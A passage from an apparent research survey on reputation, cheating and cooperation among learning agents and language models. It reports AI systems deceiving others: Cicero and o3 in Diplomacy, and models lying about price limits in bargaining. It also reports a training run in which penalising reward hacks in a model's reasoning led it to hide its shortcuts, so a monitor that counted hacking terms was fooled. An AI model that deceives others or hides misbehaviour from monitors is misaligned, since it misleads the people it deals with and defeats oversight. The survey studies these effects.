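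When the benefit of cooperating was five times its cost, the learners cooperated barely more than they did under an uninformative rule that labelled everyone bad. Even at a benefit-to-cost ratio of ten, cooperation reached only about 40%. An evolutionary model with the same assessment rule and population size had predicted up to 70% at a ratio of five.

The poor result is possible because universal defection remains an equilibrium. A good reputation is valuable only if other agents treat good and bad partners differently. Suppose that a share x of an agent's possible partners help good agents and refuse bad ones. Refusing a good partner now saves c and leaves the agent with a bad reputation in the next round. With probability x, this costs it b. Helping is therefore worthwhile if

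γxb > c, or equivalently x > c/(γb).

Anastassacos and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so with b = 5 and c = 1, x must exceed about 0.20. Learners that start with no consistent response to reputations may never reach this share. If they don't, each learns that defecting earns more reward, and the others become even less likely to find a good reputation useful.

Partner choice probably makes this problem easier to solve. In Leung and colleagues' experiment, an agent that chooses a known cooperator immediately earns more than one that chooses a known defector, even if all other agents ignore past acts, so even a defector has a reason to learn who cooperates. With random partners, a good reputation helps an agent only when others have learned to respond to it.

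The two experiments also differ in other ways. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents explored in 10% of moves, ten times as often as Leung and colleagues' agents usually did. More exploration reduced cooperation among agents with witnesses, so it may explain some of the difference in results.

### Partners who already respond

Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some of the learners with fixed agents, which always helped good partners and refused bad ones. With b/c = 5, the population shifted suddenly to reliable cooperation when fixed agents made up 20% of it. The calculation above gives almost the same threshold. In a group of ten with two fixed agents, a learner meets one of them in 22% of encounters, just above the required 20%. With one fixed agent, the figure is only 11%.

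The fixed agents raised average cooperation by cooperating themselves, and the learners also came to help good partners and refuse bad ones. The required share of fixed agents was the same in populations of other sizes, as expected from the calculation.

Agents had much more trouble when they also had to learn how to assign reputations. A randomly chosen agent judged each encounter and received no reward for it. Without further help, the learners settled on defection. Even when half the population consisted of fixed agents, the learners reached only 30% cooperation with each other.

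Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained learners with a wider range of partners. The payoffs were those of a donation game with b = 4 and c = 2, and each game had a 90% chance of continuing after every round. Cooperation could be an equilibrium because 0.9 is greater than c/b = 0.5. But two ordinary learners that each saw both players' previous actions settled on defection.

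In Baker's alternative, agents received random shares of each other's rewards during training, and the shares changed each episode. Each agent had only uncertain information about these shares, so it had to watch how another agent behaved to find out whether that agent was a friend. Baker then tested the agents in the original game, where they shared no rewards. Pairs of agents trained this way cooperated, and the agents defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

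Baker also trained groups of three, in which two random members played each round while the third watched. In one test, a trained agent watched until the final round and then met an agent it had never played before. It defected more often against an agent that always defected than against one that always cooperated. In a harder test, the trained agent first played with another trained agent, which then played against a constant defector. The first agent should have cooperated with its old partner and defected against the defector, but it often failed to distinguish between them. Baker reports averages over ten runs.

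Every agent saw every act in all of Baker's conditions, so the results do not measure the effect of visibility. They show that learners can fail to use information they already have, and that changing their training partners can correct this.

### Reputations that others see only sometimes

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* combines visibility with concern for the future. Agents meet at random to play the donation game under image scoring. Each sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. When agents always refuse partners they know to be bad, helping everyone else is stable under Q-learning if and only if

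γq > c/b.

This is Nowak and Sigmund's condition with a discount factor γ added. With b = 3 and c = 1, partners must see an agent's reputation at least 37% of the time if γ = 0.9, and at least 67% of the time if γ = 0.5.

The researchers tested this with 100 Q-learners, using q = 0.9, γ = 0.999, b = 5 and c = 1. These values give γq = 0.90, far above the required 0.20. All the learners initially preferred to defect, but they learned to help partners they thought were good. The results are averages over 100 runs.

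This setting is more favourable than the one in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment. The program made every agent refuse bad partners, so the learners did not have to discover that a bad reputation should have consequences. They only had to decide how to treat good partners. The main simulation used only one combination of q and γ, so the evidence for the exact threshold comes from the proof.

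Universal defection was still an equilibrium, and the researchers attribute the learners' move away from it to chance variation in what each learner experienced. Each learner updated its Q-values after a batch of 64 interactions. In a separate experiment with a simpler game, smaller batches made experience more variable and helped learners move from defection to cooperation sooner.

Learners can also cooperate when nothing about the past is visible. In a one-shot donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, two identical Q-learners could keep cooperating most of the time if they explored in fewer than about 29% of moves and began with high enough expectations. Defection was still the better choice, but they explored too little to estimate its value correctly. A high cooperation rate alone is therefore not evidence that visibility keeps agents cooperative.

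### Tracing the consequences of an act

Even when others respond to reputations, a learner may have trouble connecting its acts with their effects. After a donor acts, the recipient reports on it, and future partners read the report and adjust how much they give. Many other things happen before the donor sees a change in its reward. *The Reciprocity Gradient* proposes a method that calculates these effects instead of leaving the learner to infer them from changes in its reward.

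The learner first watches the other agents and builds a model of how each one gives and reports. It then replays past sequences of meetings using these models. Every step in the models is differentiable, so the learner can calculate how a small change in its giving would affect its reputation, its partners' later donations and finally its total reward. It adjusts its policy accordingly, then observes more real games and updates the models.

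In the main test, the learner played with two agents with fixed strategies. One always defected, while the other gave more when it and its partner both had good reputations. The learner decided how much to give and what to report about others. It earned 99% of the payoff in a full-cooperation benchmark. Standard reinforcement learning methods did much worse. The two in the main comparison, one of which used reputations to adjust its rewards, learned to give almost nothing to anyone.

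When each pair met only once in each role, the new method's result fell to 79%. The learner still gave different amounts to partners with different reputations, but its reports no longer depended on what the other agents had done. A report affects the reporter's payoff only indirectly, by changing how others treat each other and eventually the reporter. Without repeat meetings, this effect was apparently too weak to learn from. A related problem arises in the equilibrium models of gossip discussed earlier, where recipients gain nothing by reporting truthfully.

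Agents that learn more effectively do not necessarily cheat less. In a version based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner played with two agents that followed stern judging. It learned to respond to reputations but also defected against some partners in good standing to get the temptation payoff. The other agents in these tests never learned, so the results show how well one agent can adapt to an established population, but not whether a population of such learners would remain cooperative.

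### When reputation changes the reward

Some experiments increase cooperation by giving learners a motive beyond their own payoffs. In one version of Anastassacos and colleagues' learners, the reward combined the payoff from the actual encounter with the payoff the learner would get from meeting a copy of itself. With b = 5 and c = 1, a cooperative agent earns 4 against its copy and a defector earns 0. This "introspection" therefore favours cooperation even if nobody responds to reputations.

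Cooperation rose to about 75% at best. Some learners helped partners labelled good and refused those labelled bad, while others did the reverse. Either convention could work if everyone followed it, but mixing the two caused frequent refusals. Fixed agents helped learners settle on one meaning for the labels. When fixed agents made up 5% of the population, adding introspection brought cooperation to at least 90%.

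The same combination helped when agents had to learn how to judge each other. With fixed agents making up half the population, introspection raised cooperation from 30% to 80%. In about three quarters of cases, the learners settled on image scoring, although it was less stable than stern judging in the evolutionary models. Image scoring may have been easier to learn because agents could ignore the recipient's reputation.

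*Emergence of cooperation* builds a similar motive into the reward. It places 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, defecting against a cooperator pays 1 + t, and cooperating with a defector pays −t. An agent's reputation rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects. If r is the average reputation of an agent's neighbours on a scale from 0 to 1, its reward is

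(1 − r) × its own payoff + r × its neighbours' average payoff.

Cooperating instead of defecting lowers an agent's own payoff by t per game and raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + t)/4. It therefore increases the agent's immediate reward if

r(1 + t)/4 > (1 − r)t, or equivalently r > 4t/(1 + 5t).

At t = 0.42, the neighbours' average reputation has to exceed 0.54. So agents surrounded by cooperators have a direct reason to cooperate, even if nobody would punish them for defecting. The reputations are visible in that they affect each agent's reward, but agents do not use them to identify and refuse cheats.

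Populations could reach full cooperation when t was 0.42 or lower. At t = 0.47, runs with identical settings ended either in universal defection or in about 80% cooperation, depending on the random starting conditions. Cooperation survived if cooperators formed a large enough cluster before defectors eliminated them. A single run at this setting could therefore mislead, but the researchers used at least 20 runs for each result.

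Built-in motives would also complicate a comparison of identifiable and anonymous agents. Suppose learners receive an extra reward for a good reputation and cooperate more when others can recognise them. This result would show how being identifiable affects agents that already care about reputation, but not that agents would learn to care about it from the game's payoffs alone.

### Learning which rule to use

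A learner can also be the authority that decides how agents judge each other. In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026) trained a central agent to choose among 16 assessment rules for a population of 100. Each agent in the population followed one of three strategies: always help, never help, or help only those with good reputations. Agents sometimes imitated others who had earned more. All reputations were public, but the central agent could not see the others' strategies. At each step it saw a sample of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 interactions and chose a rule, and its reward was the population's cooperation rate.

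The researchers trained the central agent with 40 random seeds per setting and tested it from every possible mixture of strategies. Larger samples of interactions generally led to more cooperation, though not always steadily. With a sample of one interaction, the central agent did about as well as one that chose rules at random. With a sample of 1,000, it could guide the population to cooperation from many more starting mixtures. It made no progress when nearly all agents either always helped or never helped, because so few agents responded to reputations that changing the rule had little effect.

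Even with 1,000 observations, the central agent did worse than image scoring or stern judging used throughout. A larger sample gave the agent a better picture of the population but also meant it had to learn how to respond to many more situations. Pires and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. Because the population learned by imitation, the experiment does not show how reinforcement learners would react to an authority that keeps changing the rules.

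### The experiments side by side

| Study | What was visible | Possible response | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues, no witness | How others last treated the agent | Choose another partner or defect | 20 | Exploitation was most common |
| Leung and colleagues, one witness | The same, plus acts the agent witnessed | Choose another partner or defect | 20 | Over 90% mutual cooperation |
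| Dasgupta and Musolesi | Recent acts and, at some stages, public reputations | Defect or punish, and in some conditions choose another partner | 20 | Punishment promoted cooperation, but reputations and experience alone were not enough |
| Anastassacos and colleagues, learners only | Public reputations | Defect | 20 | Mostly defection at b/c = 5 |
| Anastassacos and colleagues, 20% fixed agents | Public reputations | Defect | Several | Reliable cooperation at b/c = 5 |
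| Baker, random reward sharing in training | Every act | Defect | 10 | Agents responded to acts they had only watched |
| *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* | Reputations, 90% of the time | Defect, which was compulsory against partners known to be bad | 100 | Learners moved from defection to helping good partners |
| *The Reciprocity Gradient* | Public reports and acts | Give less or report differently | Several | One learner earned 99% of the benchmark, or 79% without repeat meetings |
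| *Emergence of cooperation* | Number of cooperating neighbours, with reputations affecting the reward | Defect | At least 20 | Full cooperation at low temptation, and two possible outcomes near the threshold |
| Pires and colleagues | 1 to 1,000 interactions, seen by a central agent | Change the assessment rule | 40 | Larger samples generally helped, but good fixed rules did better |

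## Agents that break agreements or learn to conceal

Most of the cheating agents in the learning experiments could respond to punishment only by cooperating more. In richer settings, a cheating agent can also wait until punishment would do it little harm, or make its cheating harder to see.

### Contracts in Diplomacy

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, studied agents that can break agreements in Diplomacy, a game where seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate before each turn and then all move at once, and the rules do not bind them to what they agreed. If two units of equal strength try to enter Paris, neither gets in unless a third unit supports one of them. The third unit may belong to another player, so players need allies even though they are competing to win.

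The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, started with agents that could play well but not communicate. Each had a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which estimates every player's chance of winning from a given position. The researchers then let pairs of agents make contracts about the next turn. A contract between players i and j limits i to a set of moves Rᵢ and j to a set Rⱼ. A player breaks the contract by making any move outside their set.

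They tested two kinds of contract. Under a peace contract, neither player may attack the other's units or supply centres (the provinces that decide who wins), or help anyone else do so. The second kind fixes every move both players will make. To choose among such contracts, an agent simulates the next turn and multiplies the two players' estimated gains in their chances of winning. Gains of 4 percentage points each score 4 × 4 = 16, while gains of 7 and 1 score only 7. This favours deals the other player is likely to accept.

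When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not. With peace contracts the figure was 1.56.

Kramár and colleagues then introduced two kinds of agent that could break contracts. Simple deviators sign the same contracts as everyone else but choose their moves as if they had signed none. Conditional deviators assume that their partners will keep their contracts, compare their own best possible move with the best move their contracts allow, and break a contract whenever doing so looks even slightly better. Both did well against agents that always kept their contracts, and conditional deviators won two to three times as often.

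### Shunning and punishment

A player can check a partner's moves against their contract after every turn, so it detects every breach and raises no false alarms. Kramár and colleagues designed two kinds of agent that use this information. Binary negotiators make no more contracts with a player that has broken one with them. Sanctioning agents also try to make that player lose. If Vᵢ is a sanctioning agent's chance of winning and Vⱼ is the deviator's, the agent chooses moves that maximise

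Vᵢ − αVⱼ.

The weight α was 1 in the experiments, so the agent gave equal weight to reducing the deviator's chance of winning and improving its own. Suppose one move would give the agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 30%, while another would give them 17% and 15%. An ordinary agent would choose the first. A sanctioning agent scores the first at 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 and the second at 0.17 − 0.15 = 0.02, so it chooses the second, which lowers its own chance by 3 percentage points and the deviator's by 15.

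Binary negotiators greatly reduced the advantage of conditional deviators and sometimes beat them. Sanctioning agents did better still. When they outnumbered the deviators, each deviator won much less often than each sanctioning agent.

This is direct reciprocity, because only the player whose contract was broken changes its behaviour. The others can see the breach but keep making contracts with the deviator until it breaks one of theirs.

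Conditional deviators did badly partly because they broke contracts so readily that they were punished early in the game. Their value network had learned from games without contracts, so its estimates could not include the losses from provoking a sanctioning agent.

### A deviator that chooses its moment

The researchers next designed a "learned deviator", which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is above some threshold and a measure of possible retaliation is below another.

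The measure of retaliation, ψ, depends on the contract partner most likely to win. It is the smaller of that partner's chance of winning and the combined chance of all the remaining players except the deviator. If the deviator has a 55% chance, the partner 5% and the others 40%, ψ is 0.05, and the partner is too weak to do much damage. If the figures are 50%, 45% and 5%, ψ is again 0.05, but here the partner is already the deviator's only serious rival, so the deviator has little to lose by provoking it. When the partner is strong enough to do damage and is not the only serious rival, the learned deviator starts to behave like a conditional deviator.

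Kramár and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds, testing each in over 40,000 games against six sanctioning agents. The best pairs gave these results:

| | Peace contracts | Contracts that fix every move |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games with a breach that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
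| How much more often it won than a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The 1.7% advantage in the last row is relative and very small. If every game has one winner, the deviator wins about 14.5% of games and each sanctioning agent about 14.3%. The deviator waits until its opponents are weak before breaking a contract, so it was probably often ahead already. Its high success rate in games with a breach therefore does not show that breaking contracts won them.

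The late breaches fit the theory of repeated games, in which the threat of losing future cooperation deters defection only if enough rounds remain. Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes do the same, keeping their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

Until it first breaks a contract, the learned deviator has the same record as an agent that never would. A partner that looks only at past behaviour therefore gets no warning, much as with the undetectable deviations discussed earlier. But everyone can see the breach itself, so the rarity of broken contracts in these games means that agents cheat less, not that they hide it better.

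### Why punishment may not last

Kramár and colleagues describe the population of sanctioning agents as only near equilibrium, because an agent could still gain a little by changing its strategy alone. It could break contracts late in the game, as the learned deviator does, or stop punishing when punishment hurts its own results. In the example above, the sanctioning agent gave up 3 percentage points and the deviator lost 15, so the other five players gained a total of 18 without doing anything. Each player would therefore prefer somebody else to do the punishing. Punishment also hurts the punisher more as more agents break contracts, so cooperation could collapse once it starts to decline.

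The main experiments could not show whether this would happen, because the researchers froze the policy and value networks after the initial training. The learned deviator adapted only its two thresholds, and the sanctioning agents did not adapt to it. Agents that continued to learn might come to expect late betrayals and refuse contracts near the end of the game, or they might give up punishing. A deviator that could relearn its whole strategy might also find a larger advantage than 1.7%.

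Bachrach and Kramár (2022) acknowledge in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, DeepMind's summary of the work, that these incentives could gradually erode cooperation. They suggest having agents play the same opponents repeatedly, or giving agents reputations. Either could leave an agent that betrays another on the last turn of one game worse off in the next.

### Diplomacy in ordinary language

Meta's Cicero, also published in 2022, is a Diplomacy agent that negotiates in ordinary language. It combined a language model with a system for planning moves, and in 40 games in an anonymous online league it scored more than twice the human average. Meta had tried to make it largely honest, but *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England and then offered to protect England.

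Alex Duffy of the media company Every had newer language models play each other in 2025. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived its opponents.

Under a formal contract, a program can check whether a move belongs to the set Rᵢ, but in these games players can disagree about whether a move breaks a vague promise of support. Cicero's offer to England was also already misleading when Cicero made it, and England could have detected this then only by seeing Cicero's messages to Germany. Because the league was anonymous, victims could not easily recognise Cicero in a later game. Neither project compared otherwise identical games with visible and hidden deception, so they show that language models can profit from deceiving other players, but not how much visibility would reduce this.

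### Robots that stopped giving away food

Moves in Diplomacy are always visible, but agents in other settings can often influence what others learn about them. *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) studied this with robots that searched an arena for food. The robots could emit blue light and see each other's light through cameras. The researchers produced each new generation from the robots that were best at finding food, adding random mutations.

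Within a few generations, the robots were good at finding food but still emitted light at random. Because they gathered around the food, the light was brightest there and attracted competitors. Selection quickly favoured robots that emitted less light near food. According to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (2009), about 60% of the robots never emitted light near food after around 500 generations, while about 10% emitted it there most of the time. A third of the robots were strongly attracted to the light, and another third avoided it.

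The robots never completely stopped giving away information, and Mitri and colleagues explain why. When light is a reliable sign of food, a robot that lights up beside the food loses some of it to competitors. As more robots stop lighting up near food, the light becomes less informative and following it becomes less useful. A robot that does light up near food then loses less of it to competitors, so selection against lighting up there weakens. Eventually selection is only just strong enough to offset new mutations, so a little information remains.

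The robots had made no agreements, and staying dark is not obviously cheating. They also didn't need to intend to mislead anyone. The review *After 150 years of watching* draws a similar lesson from related robot experiments, in which behaviour that functions as deception emerged in very simple systems.

The same process could make signs of cheating less reliable. If partners refuse to deal with agents that show a certain sign, agents that cheat without showing it will do better than those that show it. Agents have little reason to hide a sign that nobody acts on, but such a sign does not deter cheating.

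### Training agents to bargain

Bargaining gives agents a direct reason to mislead each other. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of language models negotiate the price of goods such as rice, salt and bread. The seller had a minimum price and the buyer a higher maximum price, so both could gain from a deal. In each round, both sent a message and named a price. If the buyer offered at least as much as the seller asked, they traded at the midpoint. If they reached no deal within a fixed number of rounds, both earned nothing.

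The researchers varied whether each side knew the other's limit. Another language model, GPT-5.2, saw both limits and rated how honest each agent was about its own limit, from 0 for an outright lie to 4 for helping the other side even to its own disadvantage. A score of 2 meant the agent withheld information without misleading anyone.

Five untrained models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba scored well below 2. When an agent knew both limits and its partner did not, its average honesty was between 1.01 and 1.26. In one negotiation over a loaf of bread, Claude Opus 4.7 said it could not go below $2.30, although its real minimum was $1.32.

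This dishonesty brought little benefit. The side that knew less generally got more than half the gains from trade, contrary to what game theory predicts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the less-informed side's ambitious opening offers, which drew concessions from the better-informed side.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, to earn more. The reward was the agent's share of the possible gains, with no bonus for honesty or penalty for dishonesty. They first trained only one side, using two methods, GRPO and CISPO. The table shows how the trained agent's results changed when it knew both limits and its untrained partner did not. It gives prices as a share of the gap between the two limits.

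| Trained agent | Method | Change in price | Change in honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

Every trained agent got better prices and became less honest by the judge's ratings. The CISPO seller bargained so hard that its average sale price exceeded the buyer's maximum, and buyers who made a deal lost money on average. Its deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points.

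Some of the change in honesty may come from how the judge interpreted the offers. In one pair of examples, the seller wrote almost equally bland messages before and after training, referring both times to a deal that would suit both sides. The untrained seller asked $5.50 for salt that the buyer valued at $6.17, and the judge gave it a 2. The trained seller asked $7.00 and got a 0. The lower score seems to reflect the much more aggressive price as well as what the seller said.

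The size of the effect also depended on the training method. The researchers had replaced each reward with its rank among 16 attempts at the same negotiation. When they trained buyers without this step, the fall in honesty halved to 0.18 with CISPO but was still 0.30 with GRPO. With CISPO, the honesty scores of the buyers' untrained partners also fell a little, so the GRPO result is clearer evidence that training made the buyers less honest.

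In a further experiment, one model learned to play both roles against itself. Prices generally moved in the seller's favour rather than settling at an even split. The agents also closed fewer deals and were worse off as a group. With CISPO, when only the buyer knew both limits, the share of possible gains they achieved fell from 90% to 83%. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO.

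Agents in these negotiations have no reason to protect a reputation, because they remember nothing from earlier negotiations and a buyer never learns the seller's true minimum. The experiment shows what training for profit can do when a lie has no later consequences. It does not test whether agents would have stayed more honest if future partners could see their lies. It also covers only one trained model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

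Training one agent can also make its partner less suspicious. When the researchers trained the seller with GRPO, the untrained buyer's "credulity" score, which measures how readily it accepted claims it could not check, rose by 0.46 on a similar five-point scale. Since the buyer was not trained, the seller's new behaviour must have caused the rise. Training the seller with CISPO produced no clear change. If buyers had been responsible for reporting suspicious claims, they might have reported fewer of the GRPO seller's lies even though it had become less honest.

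### Less cheating or less visible cheating

If there are no false alarms, recorded defections equal actual defections multiplied by the detection rate. Suppose a monitor detects 90 of 100 defections, and a later record shows only 45. Agents may be defecting half as often, or they may be defecting as often as before while the detection rate has fallen to 45%. The record alone is not enough to tell which.

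Stronger penalties can cause either change. Suppose an agent gains 1 by defecting, has a 10% chance of being caught and loses L if that happens. It can also pay 0.2 to reduce the chance to 3%. Compared with cooperating, it earns 1 − 0.10L on average by defecting openly and 0.8 − 0.03L by defecting and concealing it. Its best choice depends on L:

| Loss if caught | Best choice | Share of defections detected |
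|---|---|---|
| Below 2.9 | Defect openly | 10% |
| 2.9 to 26.7 | Defect and conceal it | 3% |
| Above 26.7 | Cooperate | No defections |

If concealment were impossible, a loss of 10 would be enough to deter the agent. In the repeated donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent loses 18 if it is permanently excluded. This loss would deter open defection but not concealed defection. Raising the penalty from 2 to 18 would reduce the number of detected defections by 70% without preventing any defections.

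Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google encountered this problem. The run penalized "reward hacks", which are shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the penalty accidentally applied to that reasoning as well.

According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61% during training, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

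As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left about 11 of them unmentioned. If the total rose by 26%, in line with the features of its solutions, it would have taken 126 by the end and left about 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall is much larger because it measures terms in the reasoning, not shortcuts. A monitor that counted those terms would have recorded a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

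Google also compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could not depend on the written reasoning. The frequency of hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant in that second run, which suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the decline in the first.

The solutions revealed the problem because they contained evidence of shortcuts even when the model didn't mention them. An experiment on visible cheating needs a similar check. If agents lose reward when a monitor flags them, the experimenter should measure defections separately, for example from the full record of moves and payoffs, and should not use that measure to reward or punish the agents.

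Google's result comes from training one model. The training process applied the penalty, and no other agent read the model's reasoning, refused to deal with it or warned anyone else. In a society of agents, others might notice the harm even if the cheating agent never mentioned what it had done, and they might learn to look for different signs. We therefore cannot use the figures to predict how often agents would conceal defections from each other.

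## Experiments with language-model agents

Reinforcement learners have to discover how much a reputation matters, but language models have been trained on text about gossip, punishment and the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they may respond sensibly to a partner's record in their first game. Two 2026 studies tested this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, models that could see each other's past acts still cooperated little. In the other, gossip raised cooperation above 90% for five of eight models.

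### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six models, each with instructions to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They played four games:

- a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
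- a trust game, in which one player can invest with another, who can share the returns or keep them
- a public goods game, in which three players can pay into a pool that grows by half and is then split equally
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and the lower one earns a bonus at the other's expense

When the models played each game only once, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then tried a version in which the same partners played repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In two reputation versions, players met a new partner every round and saw that partner's last three rounds. The fuller version also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done in their own games, which could help a player tell a justified refusal to cooperate from an unprovoked one.

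The last two versions let players commit themselves. In one, players could hand their decision to a mediator, which might cooperate for everyone if all delegated and defect otherwise. In the other, they could sign a contract for payments that depended on their actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a contract could make a defector pay a cooperating partner 2 points. Defecting on a cooperator would then earn 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 2 points each player earns when both cooperate. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

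The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from full cooperation.

| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's own games only | 0.32 |
| Repeated partners | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

Theory does not explain why reputation did so badly. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium if another round is likely enough. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat of permanent punishment can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, and the actual chance was 0.8. But universal defection is also an equilibrium.

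Giving agents a fuller history brought no visible benefit. It may not have done any harm either, because the difference between the two reputation scores is smaller than the uncertainty the paper reports for each. In further tests with the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation worked better when agents saw fewer past rounds. It also worked better when another round was less likely, even though a shorter future gives a selfish agent less reason to protect its reputation.

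The models responded strongly to bad records, defecting against 80% to 100% of partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Timing may explain part of this difference, because players probably lacked a history only in the first round, before anyone had defected. Still, an agent has little reason to build a good record if partners treat it worse than no record at all.

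The single games are also an imperfect baseline. The reputation condition added more rounds as well as showing past actions, so visibility may not account for the whole rise from 0.07 to 0.32.

Contracts also depend on visible acts, because someone has to check who owes what. In CoopEval, the game program checks this without error and collects the payments automatically. Under the reputation mechanism, the players have to decide how to respond to a defection. The large gap between contracts and reputation suggests that the models had more trouble responding well to past acts than seeing them.

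### Gossip in five tones

Zhu and colleagues, who proved the gossip results discussed earlier, also built ALIGN, a system for testing language models in similar games. As in their analysis, the recipient in the donation game publishes a message about the donor's choice, but in ALIGN the message has one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism. The comparison agents play the same game without messages.

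The prompt described the game as endless, with a discount factor of 0.99. The table shows how often donors chose to help.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
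| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Each figure is an average over five runs. With gossip, the averages for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen are rough, with reported standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points. The standard errors for the other five models are 3 points or less.

The runs were also short. An agent that always helped finished with an image score of 4, so it had acted as a donor only four times. The experiment therefore shows that gossip can start cooperation, but gives little evidence of how long it would last.

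Zhu and colleagues call the first four models in the table chat models and the other four reasoning models. A fixed last round removes the selfish reason to cooperate. When the prompt included one, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, as the theory predicts, while some chat models kept cooperating. A high cooperation rate in a chat model is therefore weaker evidence that the model is protecting its reputation. The reasoning models also tended to help less when the prompt gave future rewards less weight.

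ALIGN requires recipients to publish a message, but they gain nothing by telling the truth. Their reports were mostly accurate, probably because of the models' training or the wording of the prompt. Reasoning models usually criticised a donor who defected, while chat models mostly made neutral comments.

### Cheats and false gossip

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always defected and never gossiped. The others helped it less and less as its defections accumulated and drew more criticism. In a harder test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than this pair. They could check what others wrote against their own experience, and capable models discounted the false reports.

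In another version, donors could also report on themselves. Strong reasoning models stayed cooperative and honest, while weaker models sometimes defected but claimed to have helped, and ended up with lower payoffs.

Cooperation fell sharply when the messages were replaced with a 0 or a 1, unless agents had been told which number was good. Even when told, several models cooperated less than they did with written gossip. Written messages can explain why an act deserves blame, so agents do not have to work out an assessment rule from numbers alone. The learners in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiments had similar trouble agreeing on what two reputation labels meant.

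### Why the two studies differ

CoopEval and ALIGN have no models in common, and several other differences could explain their results.

| | CoopEval with reputation | ALIGN with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Four dilemmas with two or three players | Donation game, Prisoner's Dilemma, an investment game and a market |
| Future | 80% chance of another round | Endless game, with a discount factor of 0.99 |
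| Information about a partner | Acts from the last three rounds | All past messages |
| Groups | Different models together | Apparently one model per group |
| Repetitions | Three per combination | Five per setting |

Chance is unlikely to explain these results. Five runs is a small sample, but several models went from no cooperation to more than 90%. CoopEval's averages are based on more than 50,000 decisions in total, although it repeated each combination only three times.

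The choice of games probably explains some of the gap. In CoopEval's public goods game and traveler's dilemma, most models often defected in the first round, before any of them had a reputation. In ALIGN, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated 60% of the time in the donation game but 23% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, the DeepSeek reasoning model cooperated 100% of the time in both.

The evidence is mixed on whether a longer expected future increases cooperation. ALIGN's agents generally cooperated more when the future mattered more, but in CoopEval's reputation tests, agents cooperated less when another round was more likely. CoopEval tested only probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9, so a much longer future might still change the result.

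ALIGN's prompts can also include advice on finding an equilibrium, such as checking whether changing a single decision would raise the agent's total payoff. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, this advice helped some weaker models but was not the main cause of cooperation.

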